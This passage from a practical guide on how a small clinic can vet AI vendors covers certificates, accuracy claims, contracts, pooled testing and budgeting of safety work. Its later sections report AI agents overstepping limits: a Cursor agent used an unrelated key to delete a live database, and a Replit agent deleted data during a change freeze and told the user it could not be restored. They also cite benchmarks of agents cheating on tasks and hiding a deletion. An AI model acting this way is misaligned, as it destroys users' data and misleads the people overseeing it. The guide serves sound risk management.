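In the first row, unsound vendors get the certificate as easily as sound ones, so it has no value as evidence. In the other rows, a missing certificate changes the clinic's estimate more than a certificate does. Asking whether a vendor has a SOC 2 report is therefore more useful for rejecting vendors than for choosing them.

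The table assumes that nearly all sound vendors get certified, but a good small vendor may not have the money. If only half of the sound vendors held the certificate, along with 60% of the unsound ones, 40 of the 52 holders would be sound, or 77%. That is below the 80% for all vendors, so the certificate would be a slightly bad sign.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman studied the seals that websites display to show visitors that they are trustworthy. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer at the time, did little to verify the sites it approved. Using separate data on website safety, Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. The seal appeals most to sites that need help looking respectable, which economists call adverse selection. A competing seal, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements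 and appeared to have a small positive value. Website seals are much simpler than a CPA's examination, so the result doesn't carry over directly to SOC 2. It does show that the effect of a certificate depends on how hard it is to get, and that sites with a lax one can be less trustworthy than sites without it.

A second certificate adds less than it seems to. If a vendor has an 80% chance of being sound, and 90% of sound vendors and 60% of unsound ones hold each certificate, one certificate raises that chance to 86% and a second, independent one raises it to 90%. But if the same firm prepared both certificates from the same paperwork, the second adds almost nothing.

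All of this is about whether vendors protect data. The clinic is more worried about whether the sorter catches emergencies. Vendors with bad sorters are probably about as likely to have a SOC 2 report as vendors with good ones, so a report shouldn't much change the clinic's estimate of how well the sorter works.

The organisation's own test takes five hours' work and can provide stronger evidence than even the strictest certificate in the table. Suppose a good sorter misses 1 emergency in 1,000 and a bad one misses 1 in 20. A good sorter has a 94% chance of catching all 60 invented emergencies, and a bad one has under 5%. If 80% of sorters are good, passing the test raises the chance that this one is good to 99%. The evidence is much weaker if bad sorters are only fairly bad. If they miss 1 in 100, they pass 55% of the time, and a pass raises the chance that this sorter is good only to 87%.

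Nobody publishes the share of unsound vendors that hold a given certificate. Buyers can make a rough guess by asking how often companies fail the audit.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for audits, of selling fake compliance. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) describes how the writer, a customer, joined others to study a leaked spreadsheet of audit reports. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS, 2026) reports that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical text, with the same grammatical errors. All 259 of the Type II reports had the same auditor's conclusion, word for word, including a sentence with a missing word.

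Delve denies fabricating anything. It says that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. Some repetition between audit reports is normal because auditors use standard wording for their opinions. Identical mistakes are harder to explain, but although they show that somebody copied text, they don't show that testing was skipped.

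DeepDelver's description of the process is more damaging, if true. The writer says that Delve offered customers ready-made board minutes for meetings that never happened, and that a public page listing security measures was complete before the customer had done any work. Delve's price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during the negotiation, with a second certification included. Delve also told the writer that none of its customers had ever failed an audit. If this is accurate, the reports belong in the first row of the certificate table, where holding a certificate is no evidence at all.

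The writer's own company was also at fault. It adopted policies that it knew were inaccurate, because it had nobody free to rewrite them. As a result, it gave its customers false statements, though it didn't intend to cheat anyone.

The allegations against Delve are unresolved. Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, asked the company to leave its programme over a breakdown of trust, according to Hills in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* also mentions a class action. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, stressed in May that the allegations remained unproven. Chio runs a company that sells vendor-risk software, so he has a commercial interest in doubting SOC 2, but he is right that a company can have a report without doing what it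 describes.

The AICPA had already seen signs of trouble across the industry. According to *Journal of Accountancy*'s "AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks", examinations with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests don't meet professional standards. The AICPA has told accountants who review other firms' work that checking one file is often not enough, and that they may need to compare about five. Pawlicki maintains that most companies hire credible firms and get genuine reports. This is plausible, although the AICPA has an interest in defending SOC 2.

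A clinic that can't compare five reports can still read one and look for signs that the auditor examined this particular company. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, suggests asking whether the controls reflect the risks of the industry and whether the tests suit the controls. It is a warning sign if the auditor mostly asked the vendor questions and accepted the answers. A report with a few exceptions, meaning controls that failed a test, may be more reassuring than a report with none, because the auditor evidently checked for failures.

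### Accuracy figures that failed elsewhere

Even a genuine report with honest figures can mislead a buyer whose cases differ from the vendor's. A well-known medical example is a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It came from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. Researchers measure such models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition gets a higher score than one who doesn't. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside check found 0.63. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) use this result in *Moving beyond the benchmarks* to show how a model can seem successful until somebody tests it on the patients it will serve.

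Andrew Wong and colleagues published that check in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found part of the explanation, which was that the model had been responding to signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. It scored 0.87 when they counted its predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and about 0.5 when they counted only those made before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection.

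Both studies tested Epic's original model. Epic released an overhauled version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, so the 0.63 doesn't describe the current version. The same mistake could easily affect the clinic's sorter. If the vendor tested it on old conversations in which a nurse had already replied "go to the emergency room", the accuracy figure would be excellent but wouldn't show whether the sorter can recognise an emergency without the nurse's reply.

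A regulator's approval isn't enough evidence either. Bielick and colleagues cite a finding that 57% of the AI-enabled medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had not been clinically validated.

Schools have had similar trouble with AI that looks for weapons. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv Technologies, which sells walk-through scanners, of making false claims about their ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless items. The FTC's complaint describes a school where the scanners missed a seven-inch knife, which somebody then used to stab a student. Under a settlement, Evolv is banned from making unsupported claims about detection and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

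A centre for sports security at an American university independently tested Evolv's scanners. BBC News reported in 2022 that the scanners had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, and that the public version of the test report left this out. The sample was small, but the result would have been enough to warn a school that knives were a problem. A buyer should therefore ask for the full report.

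Antioch High School in Nashville used a different product, Omnilert's software for detecting guns in security camera footage. In January 2025 a student shot and killed another student there, and the software raised no alarm in time. According to the school district, the cameras were not positioned to see the gun clearly. Omnilert could fairly say that its software can't recognise a gun that no camera shows, but the school needed to know how often the cameras and software together would detect a gun. If the cameras show 30% of guns and the software recognises 95% of those, the school will get an alarm for fewer than 3 guns in 10.

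False alarms have also hurt people. In October 2025 Omnilert's software mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun at a high school in Baltimore County, and armed police handcuffed him. School security staff had already cancelled the alert, but the principal hadn't realised this and called for help. Testing the software's accuracy alone would not have revealed that the principal could miss a cancellation. The clinic might have a similar problem if a patient writes "please see photo" and attaches a picture of an infected wound, because the sorter may read text well but never open the picture.

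### Questions to put to a vendor

Seven questions are enough for a small buyer, and the clinic should put them in writing. DeepDelver complains that Delve responded to written questions by proposing a call, on which its staff were charming but hard to get clear answers from.

| Question | A good answer | An answer that counts against the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Which product and which months did the auditor examine? | It names the product the clinic uses, and recent dates | "We're SOC 2 certified" |
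| Who was the auditor, and can we read the full report? | A named firm, with the report under a confidentiality agreement | A badge or a one-page summary |
| How often does the product make the error we fear? | "It missed 9 of 1,200 urgent messages" | "It's 99% accurate" |
| Whose cases were they, and who decided the right answers? | Real messages from clinics, labelled by nurses before they saw the result | A public benchmark, or no answer |
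| Whose model does it run on, and what happens when that changes? | It names the model, retests it and tells customers | "Our AI is always improving" |
| Can we test it on our own cases? | Yes, through a dummy account | No, or the licence forbids it |
| What failure did a customer report last year, and what did you change? | A specific story | "There haven't been any" |

Nine misses in 1,200 give an upper bound of about 1.3% on the miss rate, whereas the clinic's 60 invented messages could only bring that bound down to 5%. The main reason to question vendors is to get figures like this. A claim of "99% accurate" is useless by comparison, since a sorter that marked every message as routine would score higher.

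A record without failures is not reassuring either. A vendor that handled 60,000 urgent messages a year with no misses would have a miss rate below 1 in 20,000, and it is far more likely that nobody is counting the misses.

IANS recommends checking whether the audit firm has a business relationship with the platform that prepared the paperwork, and how many clients the firm audits each year. Some vendors will find these questions strange from a 45-person clinic, and a few won't know the answers. It is worth asking again, perhaps with someone more senior, before holding this against a vendor.

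Bielick and colleagues argue that vendors should supply ready-made tools for testing a system on local patients, instead of leaving the job to the buyer. They also raise the possibility that places without the resources to evaluate AI safely shouldn't use it. That rule would be hard to follow for a clinic whose staff already have all six uses running, but the clinic can reasonably ask the vendor to provide the dummy account as a condition of its business.

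The clinic doesn't need to question every vendor. KPMG's Tahirkheli would match the level of testing and certification to an agent's purpose, authority, access and potential impact, and the clinic can use the same factors to decide which vendors to question first. Here, those are the vendors of the message sorter and the agent. Questioning them, reading their replies and skimming two audit reports might take six hours. The billing tool's vendor can wait until renewal.

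### Contract terms worth asking for

A vendor's answers describe the product on the day it gives them. Six contract terms would help keep them true, or at least tell the clinic when they stop being true:

1. The vendor gives two weeks' written notice before it changes the underlying model or its instructions, and lets the clinic try the new version first.
2. The clinic may test the product and share the results with other customers. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing test results.
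3. The vendor tells the clinic within days if it learns of a serious failure at another customer.
4. The vendor keeps a log of everything the agent changes, and the clinic can download the log and its own records at any time.
5. The vendor doesn't train models on patients' messages without permission, and names the other companies that receive them.
6. The contract includes the accuracy the vendor claimed, and the clinic can leave without penalty if the product falls short of it.

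The sixth would have helped the schools that bought Evolv's scanners, some of which could cancel their contracts only because the FTC stepped in. It works best with a specific number the clinic can check, such as "fewer than 2 misses in 100 urgent test messages", rather than a vague claim like "industry-leading accuracy".

The clinic should also read the clause that limits the vendor's liability, which many software contracts cap at about a year's fees. If the agent costs $5,000 a year and destroys patient records worth $2 million, the clinic might recover $5,000. The clinic probably can't negotiate the cap away, but it should know about it before deciding what the agent may delete.

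Small customers mostly get standard terms, and a vendor with 1,000 clinics won't rewrite its contract for one of them. But some terms are easy for the vendor to grant, and the clinic has more influence before it signs than afterwards. Notice of changes is the term most worth pressing for, because every test the clinic runs applies only to the version it tested. A vendor may refuse for an innocent reason, such as not being promised notice by the company that supplies its model. Without notice, the clinic would have to rely on its monthly test to detect changes.

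## Sharing tests and incident reports among small deployers

Other clinics use the same message sorter, and together they see far more emergencies than any one clinic. Suppose 200 clinics like this one pool their records, which cover about 12,000 urgent messages a year. If the sorter misses 5% of them, the clinics will record about 600 misses and can estimate the miss rate at roughly 4.6% to 5.4%. A single clinic would expect three misses at that rate and could easily see one or five. The group could also tell a miss rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000, because the first would produce about 120 misses a year and the second about 12.

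### What pooling does to the upper bound

The rule of three works for a group as well as for one clinic. If each of the 200 clinics reviews 300 random messages and finds no errors, the group has 60,000 error-free cases, and the upper bound on the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20,000. But that bound covers errors of every kind. Only about 120 of the 60,000 messages would be urgent, so the upper bound on the share of urgent messages missed is 2.5%, which is little assurance for 2,000 hours of reading.

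Urgent messages are a better thing to pool. The table assumes that the sorter passes every test.

| What each clinic does | Hours per clinic | Upper bound on missed emergencies, one clinic | Upper bound, 200 clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 300 random messages | 10 | No useful bound | 2.5% |
| Replays last year's 60 urgent messages | About 1 | 5% | 0.025% |
| Writes and sends 5 invented emergencies | Under half an hour | 45% | 0.3% |

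Test messages describing invented emergencies take very little effort to write, and 200 people writing five each will probably think of stranger ones than one nurse and one doctor writing 60.

### When results can be added together

The clinics have to test the same version. If the vendor updates the sorter every three months and the clinics spread their random checks over the year, each version is checked on only 15,000 messages, and the bound on all errors is 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 20,000. Most clinics won't know the version number, so they should at least record the date of each check.

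They also need similar settings and patients, because a pooled rate can hide poor results at one clinic. Suppose the sorter misses 1 emergency in 1,000 at 199 clinics and 1 in 5 at the last one, where many patients write in a language it handles badly. The group would record about 24 misses in 12,000 emergency messages. That rate of 0.2% looks reassuring, but half the misses would be at one clinic. The group should list results clinic by clinic, and each clinic should keep running its own monthly test.

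Selective reporting can make the pooled results misleading. Suppose the sorter gets 1 message in 200 wrong. About 44 of the 200 clinics will, by luck, find no errors in their 300 messages. If only those clinics report, because the others are embarrassed or their licences forbid publishing test results, the group will have 13,200 error-free cases and calculate an upper bound on the error rate of 1 in 4,400, which is 22 times lower than the true rate. Clinics can guard against this by signing up before they test, so that missing results are visible.

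Finally, the clinics need to agree on what counts as a miss. One clinic may count only cases where a patient was harmed, while another counts every urgent message sorted as routine, even if a nurse opened it ten minutes later. A workable definition is that a miss occurs when the sorter marks a message routine but a nurse who hasn't seen that label says it needed an answer the same day. The clinics can then compare counts without sharing any patient's messages.

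Clinics that share tests can all miss the same failures. If all 200 clinics send the sorter the same 60 messages, they have run one test 200 times, and the bound stays at about 5%. A vendor that sees the shared messages may also tune the product to pass them. And if no clinic tests a message with a photo attached, the tests won't show how the sorter handles one, however many clinics take part.

### Clinic networks

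Somebody has to collect the results, remind clinics that are late and notice when a clinic's numbers look odd. One full-time coordinator at the clinic's rate of $80 an hour would cost about $160,000 a year, or $800 for each of 200 clinics. That is a tenth of what this clinic spends on checking AI, so the job suits an organisation that the clinics already pay for or belong to.

American community health centres, which serve patients with little access to other care, have networks and state associations. Fierce Healthcare describes a plan by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry body, to make these groups into hubs for AI oversight. Many centres already buy a records system together, and the plan would extend that shared infrastructure to validating and monitoring models. CHAI would vet the vendors. In an interview that CHAI published, staff of Iowa's association say they joined because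 their health centres didn't know where to start with AI. The Massachusetts association, Mass League, asks centres to include its staff in meetings with AI vendors so that it can pass on what they learn.

*Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes the pilot of the Health AI Partnership, another American collaboration, as a hub-and-spoke network that connects poorer providers with outside experts for technical, regulatory and legal support. According to Healthcare IT News' *5 under-resourced health centers tackle AI's challenges together*, the first five centres meet regularly to work through their problems. Their projects are AI scribes, a tool that predicts missed appointments, a sepsis warning and software that reads eye scans. The centres can give each other good advice, but their tools are so different that they have few test results to combine.

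Pooling is more plausible where many clinics share a vendor. Healthcare Innovation's *NACHC, eClinicalWorks Partner to Advance AI at Community Health Centers* reports that the records company eClinicalWorks supports 850 of America's 1,512 community health centres. If a few hundred of them tested one AI feature in the same month, that would match the arithmetic above fairly well. So far these networks mostly offer guidance, playbooks and help. There is little evidence that joint validation finds faults a single clinic would miss.

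### Shared questionnaires

Public agencies in the United States have pooled their questions to vendors through the GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José founded in November 2023 and which had over 850 public agencies by August 2025. Its FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors about matters such as purpose, training data and performance. Anyone can copy the questions from the template on San José's website. Vendors write the answers at their own expense, and the coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable registry. Membership is for government bodies, though vendors can take part in some of the work. The GovAI Coalition's *Committees & Working Groups* restricts the procurement committee to agencies and civil society, so a charity might be able to join it but a private clinic would not.

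*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 vendors and public officials, found that vendors explained what their products were for much better than how well they performed. Twenty-one of the 39 FactSheets gave no performance results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric. Others gave a score without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset.

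Vendors have reason to be vague because the forms are voluntary and public, and any weakness they admit is also visible to competitors and future customers. Some vendors treated the form as advertising, and one said it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". The coalition mainly checks that forms are complete and leaves each agency to judge the answers, so hundreds of agencies can read the same vague sentence, each assuming that another has looked into it.

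Kuehnert and colleagues partnered with the coalition's leaders, which makes their criticism more persuasive. They still find the form useful for starting a conversation. One official said a vendor answered more openly because it "knew it wasn't a 'gotcha.'" An agency that asks what a vendor means by "human review" may learn more from the reply than from the form. The clinic could also use its seven questions to start a conversation, and share the replies with other customers if the vendor agrees.

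Small organisations outside government can borrow from other published lists. The American Civil Liberties Union's nine-page *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) covers topics including bias, copyright and privacy. Vendors need to complete it only if the generative features cannot be switched off. The same rule makes sense for a clinic, since switching off an unneeded feature takes less time than reading a completed questionnaire.

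### Vetting software for schools

Australia and New Zealand go further and pay experts to read suppliers' answers. Their Safer Technologies 4 Schools (ST4S) programme assesses software that schools might buy. Education Services Australia, a not-for-profit company owned by Australia's education ministers, runs ST4S. Suppliers can take part for free, according to Education Services Australia's *Safer Technologies 4 Schools*, so the public bears most of the cost of the reviews.

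The New Zealand Ministry of Education explains that a supplier first answers questions about its own product. Experts then review the answers and give the product a risk rating. Products rated low or medium risk can display a badge, which anyone can look up. Staff at state schools can log in to read the full reports, including those on products without a badge, and private schools can ask for them by email. In Australia, the Victorian Department of Education requires schools to look for a report before they buy or renew software. A school with one part-time IT person can get a second opinion this way by logging in.

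The scheme's rules on AI also show how a shared check can miss the same problems for every school that relies on it. ST4S (2024) required suppliers to test for attempts to get round a tool's restrictions, for leaks of personal information and for inappropriate content. A tool could pass all three tests and still mark essays badly. The same version excluded some of the uses a school would most want someone to examine, including biometrics, student monitoring and administrative decisions such as automated enrolment ratings. Excluding them is better than giving them a badge, provided schools understand that "not assessable" is a warning. The list may have changed, since ST4S has published newer versions of its framework and a separate standard for responsible AI.

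### Incident reports

Pooled tests help least with the agent's worst failure, wiping the patient records, and incident reports are more useful here. If the chance is 1% a year, as the clinic guesses, one clinic would wait about a century on average to see it happen. Among 200 clinics, there is an 87% chance that it happens to at least one in any given year. The others can then remove the agent's permission to delete if they hear in time, which they won't if a single bad update hits every clinic on the same morning.

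Free public collections of incidents are available. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from users' public posts. An AI classifier labelled 622 as destructive actions and rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified and come from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, where programmers post complaints. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, is more selective. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception.

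Neither list can give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times agents did the same jobs without trouble. Severe harm appears in 3.4% of the reports, but those reports are complaints, and people don't usually post about an agent that worked. The lists can help deployers think of what could go wrong. Half an hour of reading about deleted files would improve the IT contractor's answer to "what is the worst credible outcome?"

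Legal reporting duties cover only some incidents. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, deployers of those systems must tell the provider about a serious incident, and the provider must report it to the authorities. This doesn't necessarily warn other deployers, such as a neighbouring clinic. In the United States, hospitals must report deaths that a medical device may have caused, and the Food and Drug Administration publishes such reports, but doctors' offices are exempt.

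A group of clinics can use a simpler system, in which each report gives the date, the tool, what went in (without the patient's details), what came out, what should have come out, and who noticed the error. Each clinic also sends a monthly count of the urgent messages it handled, even when nothing went wrong, so that the group can calculate a rate of reported errors.

### Public comparisons of models

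In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a free public comparison of AI models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and didn't report it.

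Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and publishes the data, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents a clinic from checking whether any scenario resembles its own work.

A gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be luck, but smaller gaps are less conclusive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may or may not be much better than Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. The two Google scores are also a good reason to ask vendors about updates. If a vendor moved an agent from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon, the agent would be running on a model that cheats about an eighth as often in these tests.

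The clinic can't multiply these figures by its own workload. If its agent makes 10,000 changes a year, a score of 0.8% doesn't predict 80 bad changes. Most appointment changes offer no shortcut, and the vendor's instructions and the agent's permissions also affect what it does.

An agent's setting can matter as much as the model it uses. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, with no teammates' work visible, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore weak evidence about one that works from other agents' output.

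Definitions and rankings also differ between tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule. It finds these cases with an AI monitor, which may miss some, so it treats its results as lower bounds. Its percentages shouldn't be compared directly with Gray Swan's. Within Gray Swan's tracker, models also rank differently depending on the behaviour tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. If the clinic's agent reads messages from patients, that score matters as much as the one for cheating.

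Using the tracker takes about ten minutes once the vendor has named the model. A score near 60% would justify asking for a different model and, that same day, removing the agent's permission to delete records, but a score near 1% doesn't justify granting that permission. The tracker doesn't cover medical accuracy, so it is little help for the message sorter.

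## Dividing a fixed number of hours between testing, limiting harm and refusing a use

The clinic has more useful jobs than it can do in 100 hours. It could write made-up emergencies as tests, question vendors, check billing codes, restrict what the agent may do, or switch a tool off. It can't decide which to do first just by ranking the risks by size because, as Cox argued, some large risks take far more work to reduce than some small ones.

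### Expected loss removed per hour

A better ranking compares the jobs, by how much expected loss each one removes for every hour it takes:

expected loss removed per hour = probability × loss × fraction removed / hours

The fraction removed is the share of the expected loss that the job takes away. For the agent destroying the patient records, the clinic's guess of a 1% yearly chance and a $2 million loss gives an expected loss of $20,000. Six hours spent restricting the agent's permissions and testing the backups would remove about 90% of that, or $3,000 an hour. Billing errors cost $8,000 a year, and 20 hours of checking codes would remove about half, or $200 an hour. An hour costs the clinic $80, so both jobs pay, but the agent comes first by a wide margin. (The risk matrix put billing first.)

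The larger risk shouldn't always get the hours. Suppose the vendor refused to change the agent's permissions, and the clinic's only option was to spend 50 hours reading the agent's log, hoping to remove a tenth of the $20,000 risk. That would save $40 an hour, half of what the hours cost. The clinic should then spend the time checking billing codes instead, and consider dropping the agent.

Each job also leaves less expected loss for the next one to remove. Suppose the clinic spends two of the six hours on permissions and removes 80% of the $20,000 expected loss, which saves $8,000 an hour. Spending the other four on backups removes half of the remaining $4,000, which saves $500 an hour. Another ten hours that halved the last $2,000 would save only $100 an hour, so the clinic should move on to billing, even if people still worry more about the agent. It should redo these sums after each job.

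The clinic can compare jobs even when some losses don't convert into dollars. A simple rule in the patient portal, with no AI, could send a nurse every message containing words such as "chest" or "bleeding" on the day it arrives. That would be 600 messages a year, 50 of them urgent, and reading them at a minute each would take ten hours. If the sorter misses 1 emergency in 100 whatever the wording, the nurse would catch one missed emergency every two years on average. The same ten hours of billing checks would save $2,000 a year. Most people can choose between those without putting a price on a life. The choice is harder if the sorter misses only 1 in 1,000, because the nurse would then catch one missed emergency every 20 years, at a cost of $40,000 in forgone savings. The sorter is also probably better than average at messages that mention chest pain, so the true gain is smaller.

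### When a test is worth its hours

Restricting the agent reduces risk directly, whereas a test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result. A test is therefore worth the hours only if some result would change a decision. The value of information is decision theorists' term for how much a result is expected to improve the decision.

The sorter again has an 80% chance of being good (missing 1 in 1,000 emergencies) and a 20% chance of being bad (missing 1 in 20). Without a test, the clinic should expect 0.65 missed emergencies a year. A bad sorter has a 95% chance of failing the five-hour test with 60 invented emergencies, and a good one has a 6% chance. If the clinic would replace a sorter that failed with one as accurate as a good sorter, the expected number falls to 0.09 a year. The five hours of testing therefore prevent, on average, more than one missed emergency every two years.

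The test prevents no harm if the clinic would keep the sorter whatever the result. It might, because sorting 30,000 messages by hand would take 500 hours and changing vendors is a nuisance. The lead nurse should get the practice manager to agree on how to respond to the result before writing any test messages. About one failure in five would be due to chance, with a good sorter, so a sensible response to one miss is to test another 60 messages and count both sets together.

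This reasoning rules out several tests that seem responsible. The IT contractor could spend ten hours checking 300 of the agent's ordinary changes, but the clinic would remove the agent's permission to delete records whatever the result. Reading the CVs that the screener rejects could reveal unfair rejections, but the clinic could read all 150 applications in ten hours, at four minutes each, and would then not need the screener.

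The method's weakness is that people have to name the possible results in advance. Reading a random sample of messages is useful mainly for finding errors nobody has thought of, and no one can calculate the value of finding those. That justifies a few hours of random reading each year, but not a large share of the available hours.

### Break-even probability

The $3,000 an hour for the agent depends on the 1% chance, which is a guess. The clinic can avoid defending that guess by calculating the chance at which the work would only break even. Six hours cost $480 and avert 90% of a $2 million loss, or $1.8 million, so the break-even probability is 480 / 1,800,000, or about 1 in 3,750 a year. The clinic's guess could be 37 times too high and the work would still be worth doing.

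The clinic's staff cannot tell a yearly chance of 1% from one of 0.3%. They can more easily judge whether it is above 1 in 3,750, at which 200 similar clinics would together have one such loss about every 19 years. That judgement also shows that refining the 1% estimate would waste time, since almost no finding would change the decision.

The $80 wage understates the cost when hours are scarce. If the six hours would otherwise have gone to billing checks worth $200 an hour, the clinic gives up $1,200, and the break-even probability rises to 1 in 1,500, which is still far below the guess.

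Under the break-even test, a large enough loss can justify any safeguard. If someone imagines a $2 billion lawsuit, the same $480 breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 4 million, and the clinic would never run out of remote disasters to guard against. The screening rule that an outcome must be credible excludes most of these. Many safeguards can also pass the test individually while their total hours exceed the budget. Ranking them by break-even probability doesn't solve this, because it treats all failures as equally likely. The break-even figure helps the clinic decide whether a safeguard belongs on the list when the probability of the failure is unknown, but someone still has to judge the order.

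### Preparing for the worst case

Another rule, which decision theorists call minimax, is to choose the plan whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. It appeals to a clinic that could not survive losing its records, and it doesn't require anyone to make up probabilities.

The worst-case rule gives poor advice when applied strictly. After the clinic restricts the agent and tests its backups, both safeguards could still fail and the records could still be lost, so under the rule these measures count for nothing, even though they make that loss far less likely. Only measures that make the loss impossible count, such as dropping the agent. Four of the six uses could contribute to a death, so no plan that keeps any of those four improves the worst case, and the rule can't guide how the clinic spends its remaining hours.

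A less extreme version of this rule compares regret, the difference between what a choice cost and what the best choice would have cost in hindsight. If the clinic spends six hours on the safeguard and nothing happens, its regret is $480. If it skips the safeguard and loses the records, its regret is nearly $1.8 million. Choosing the option with the smaller maximum regret favours the safeguard, but a far-fetched $2 billion loss would distort this comparison as easily as it distorts the break-even calculation.

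The clinic could also reserve a fixed share of its hours, say 40 of the 100, for failures that could kill someone or force the clinic to close. Insurers reject claims every week, while missed emergencies almost never happen, so without a reserve the billing work tends to expand. But the share is arbitrary, and it can cost money. If the best remaining work on severe failures removes $50 of expected loss an hour, each hour kept back from billing loses $150. People may also fill reserved hours with useless tests. The clinic can reduce the waste by spending the reserve on limiting harm first and returning any hours left in October to the general budget.

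The clinic could reasonably rank options by expected loss removed per hour where it has counts, use break-even probabilities where it doesn't, and keep the reserve as a minimum.

### Agents that deleted live data

The clinic's worst case for its agent has already happened to small software companies. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem while working in a test copy of the system. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The storage held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people who had come to collect a car.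 IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but they were only text, and the key it used allowed everything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own explanation, Abdelwahab writes that the key covered the customer's whole account because Railway hadn't made the narrower options obvious. A person who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions made by a program using the key were immediate. Railway recovered the data and now holds all deletions for 48 hours.

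In the second case, Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses at DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's Claude Code in February 2026 to move a website. He also used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description, but the description of his live course platform was still on his old computer. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published as alexeyondata, he explains that the agent's clean-up command deleted the platform, two and a half years of students' work and every automatic backup. Amazon's support staff found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

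Grigorev had put both projects in one setup, against the agent's advice, to save $5 to $10 a month. A 1% yearly chance of a $12,000 loss would cancel even the largest saving, $120 a year.

Fortune (2025) reported that instructions also failed in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes. The agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

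All three got their data back, so $2 million may be too high for a typical loss. If nine in ten deletions could be reversed at little cost, the clinic's expected loss would be about $2,000, and the six hours would still reduce it by $300 an hour, more than billing checks do. Like the public incident lists, the cases don't show how often deletions happen. They also involved developers whose agents could run almost any command, while an appointment agent can probably do less. The clinic should ask its vendor which account the agent logs in with and what that account can delete.

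### Limits that work whatever the probability

Several baseline controls take so little time that an organisation can apply them to every use without first assessing its risk. None of them requires an accurate miss rate.

The billing tool needs to read notes and propose codes, but it doesn't need to submit claims. Read-only access to records is enough for the agent, though it does need to be able to change appointments. Setting these limits usually takes a change on a settings page and a phone call.

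**Approval before irreversible actions.** IANS's advisers suggest requiring more approval for actions with greater impact. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with people approving individual decisions only where the value is high or the person affected is vulnerable. At the clinic, the agent could move appointments on its own and cancel them with a receptionist's approval, but it could not delete records even with approval. If the agent makes 10,000 changes a year and each approval takes 20 seconds, approving every change takes about 56 hours, while approving only the 3% that are hard to undo takes less than two.

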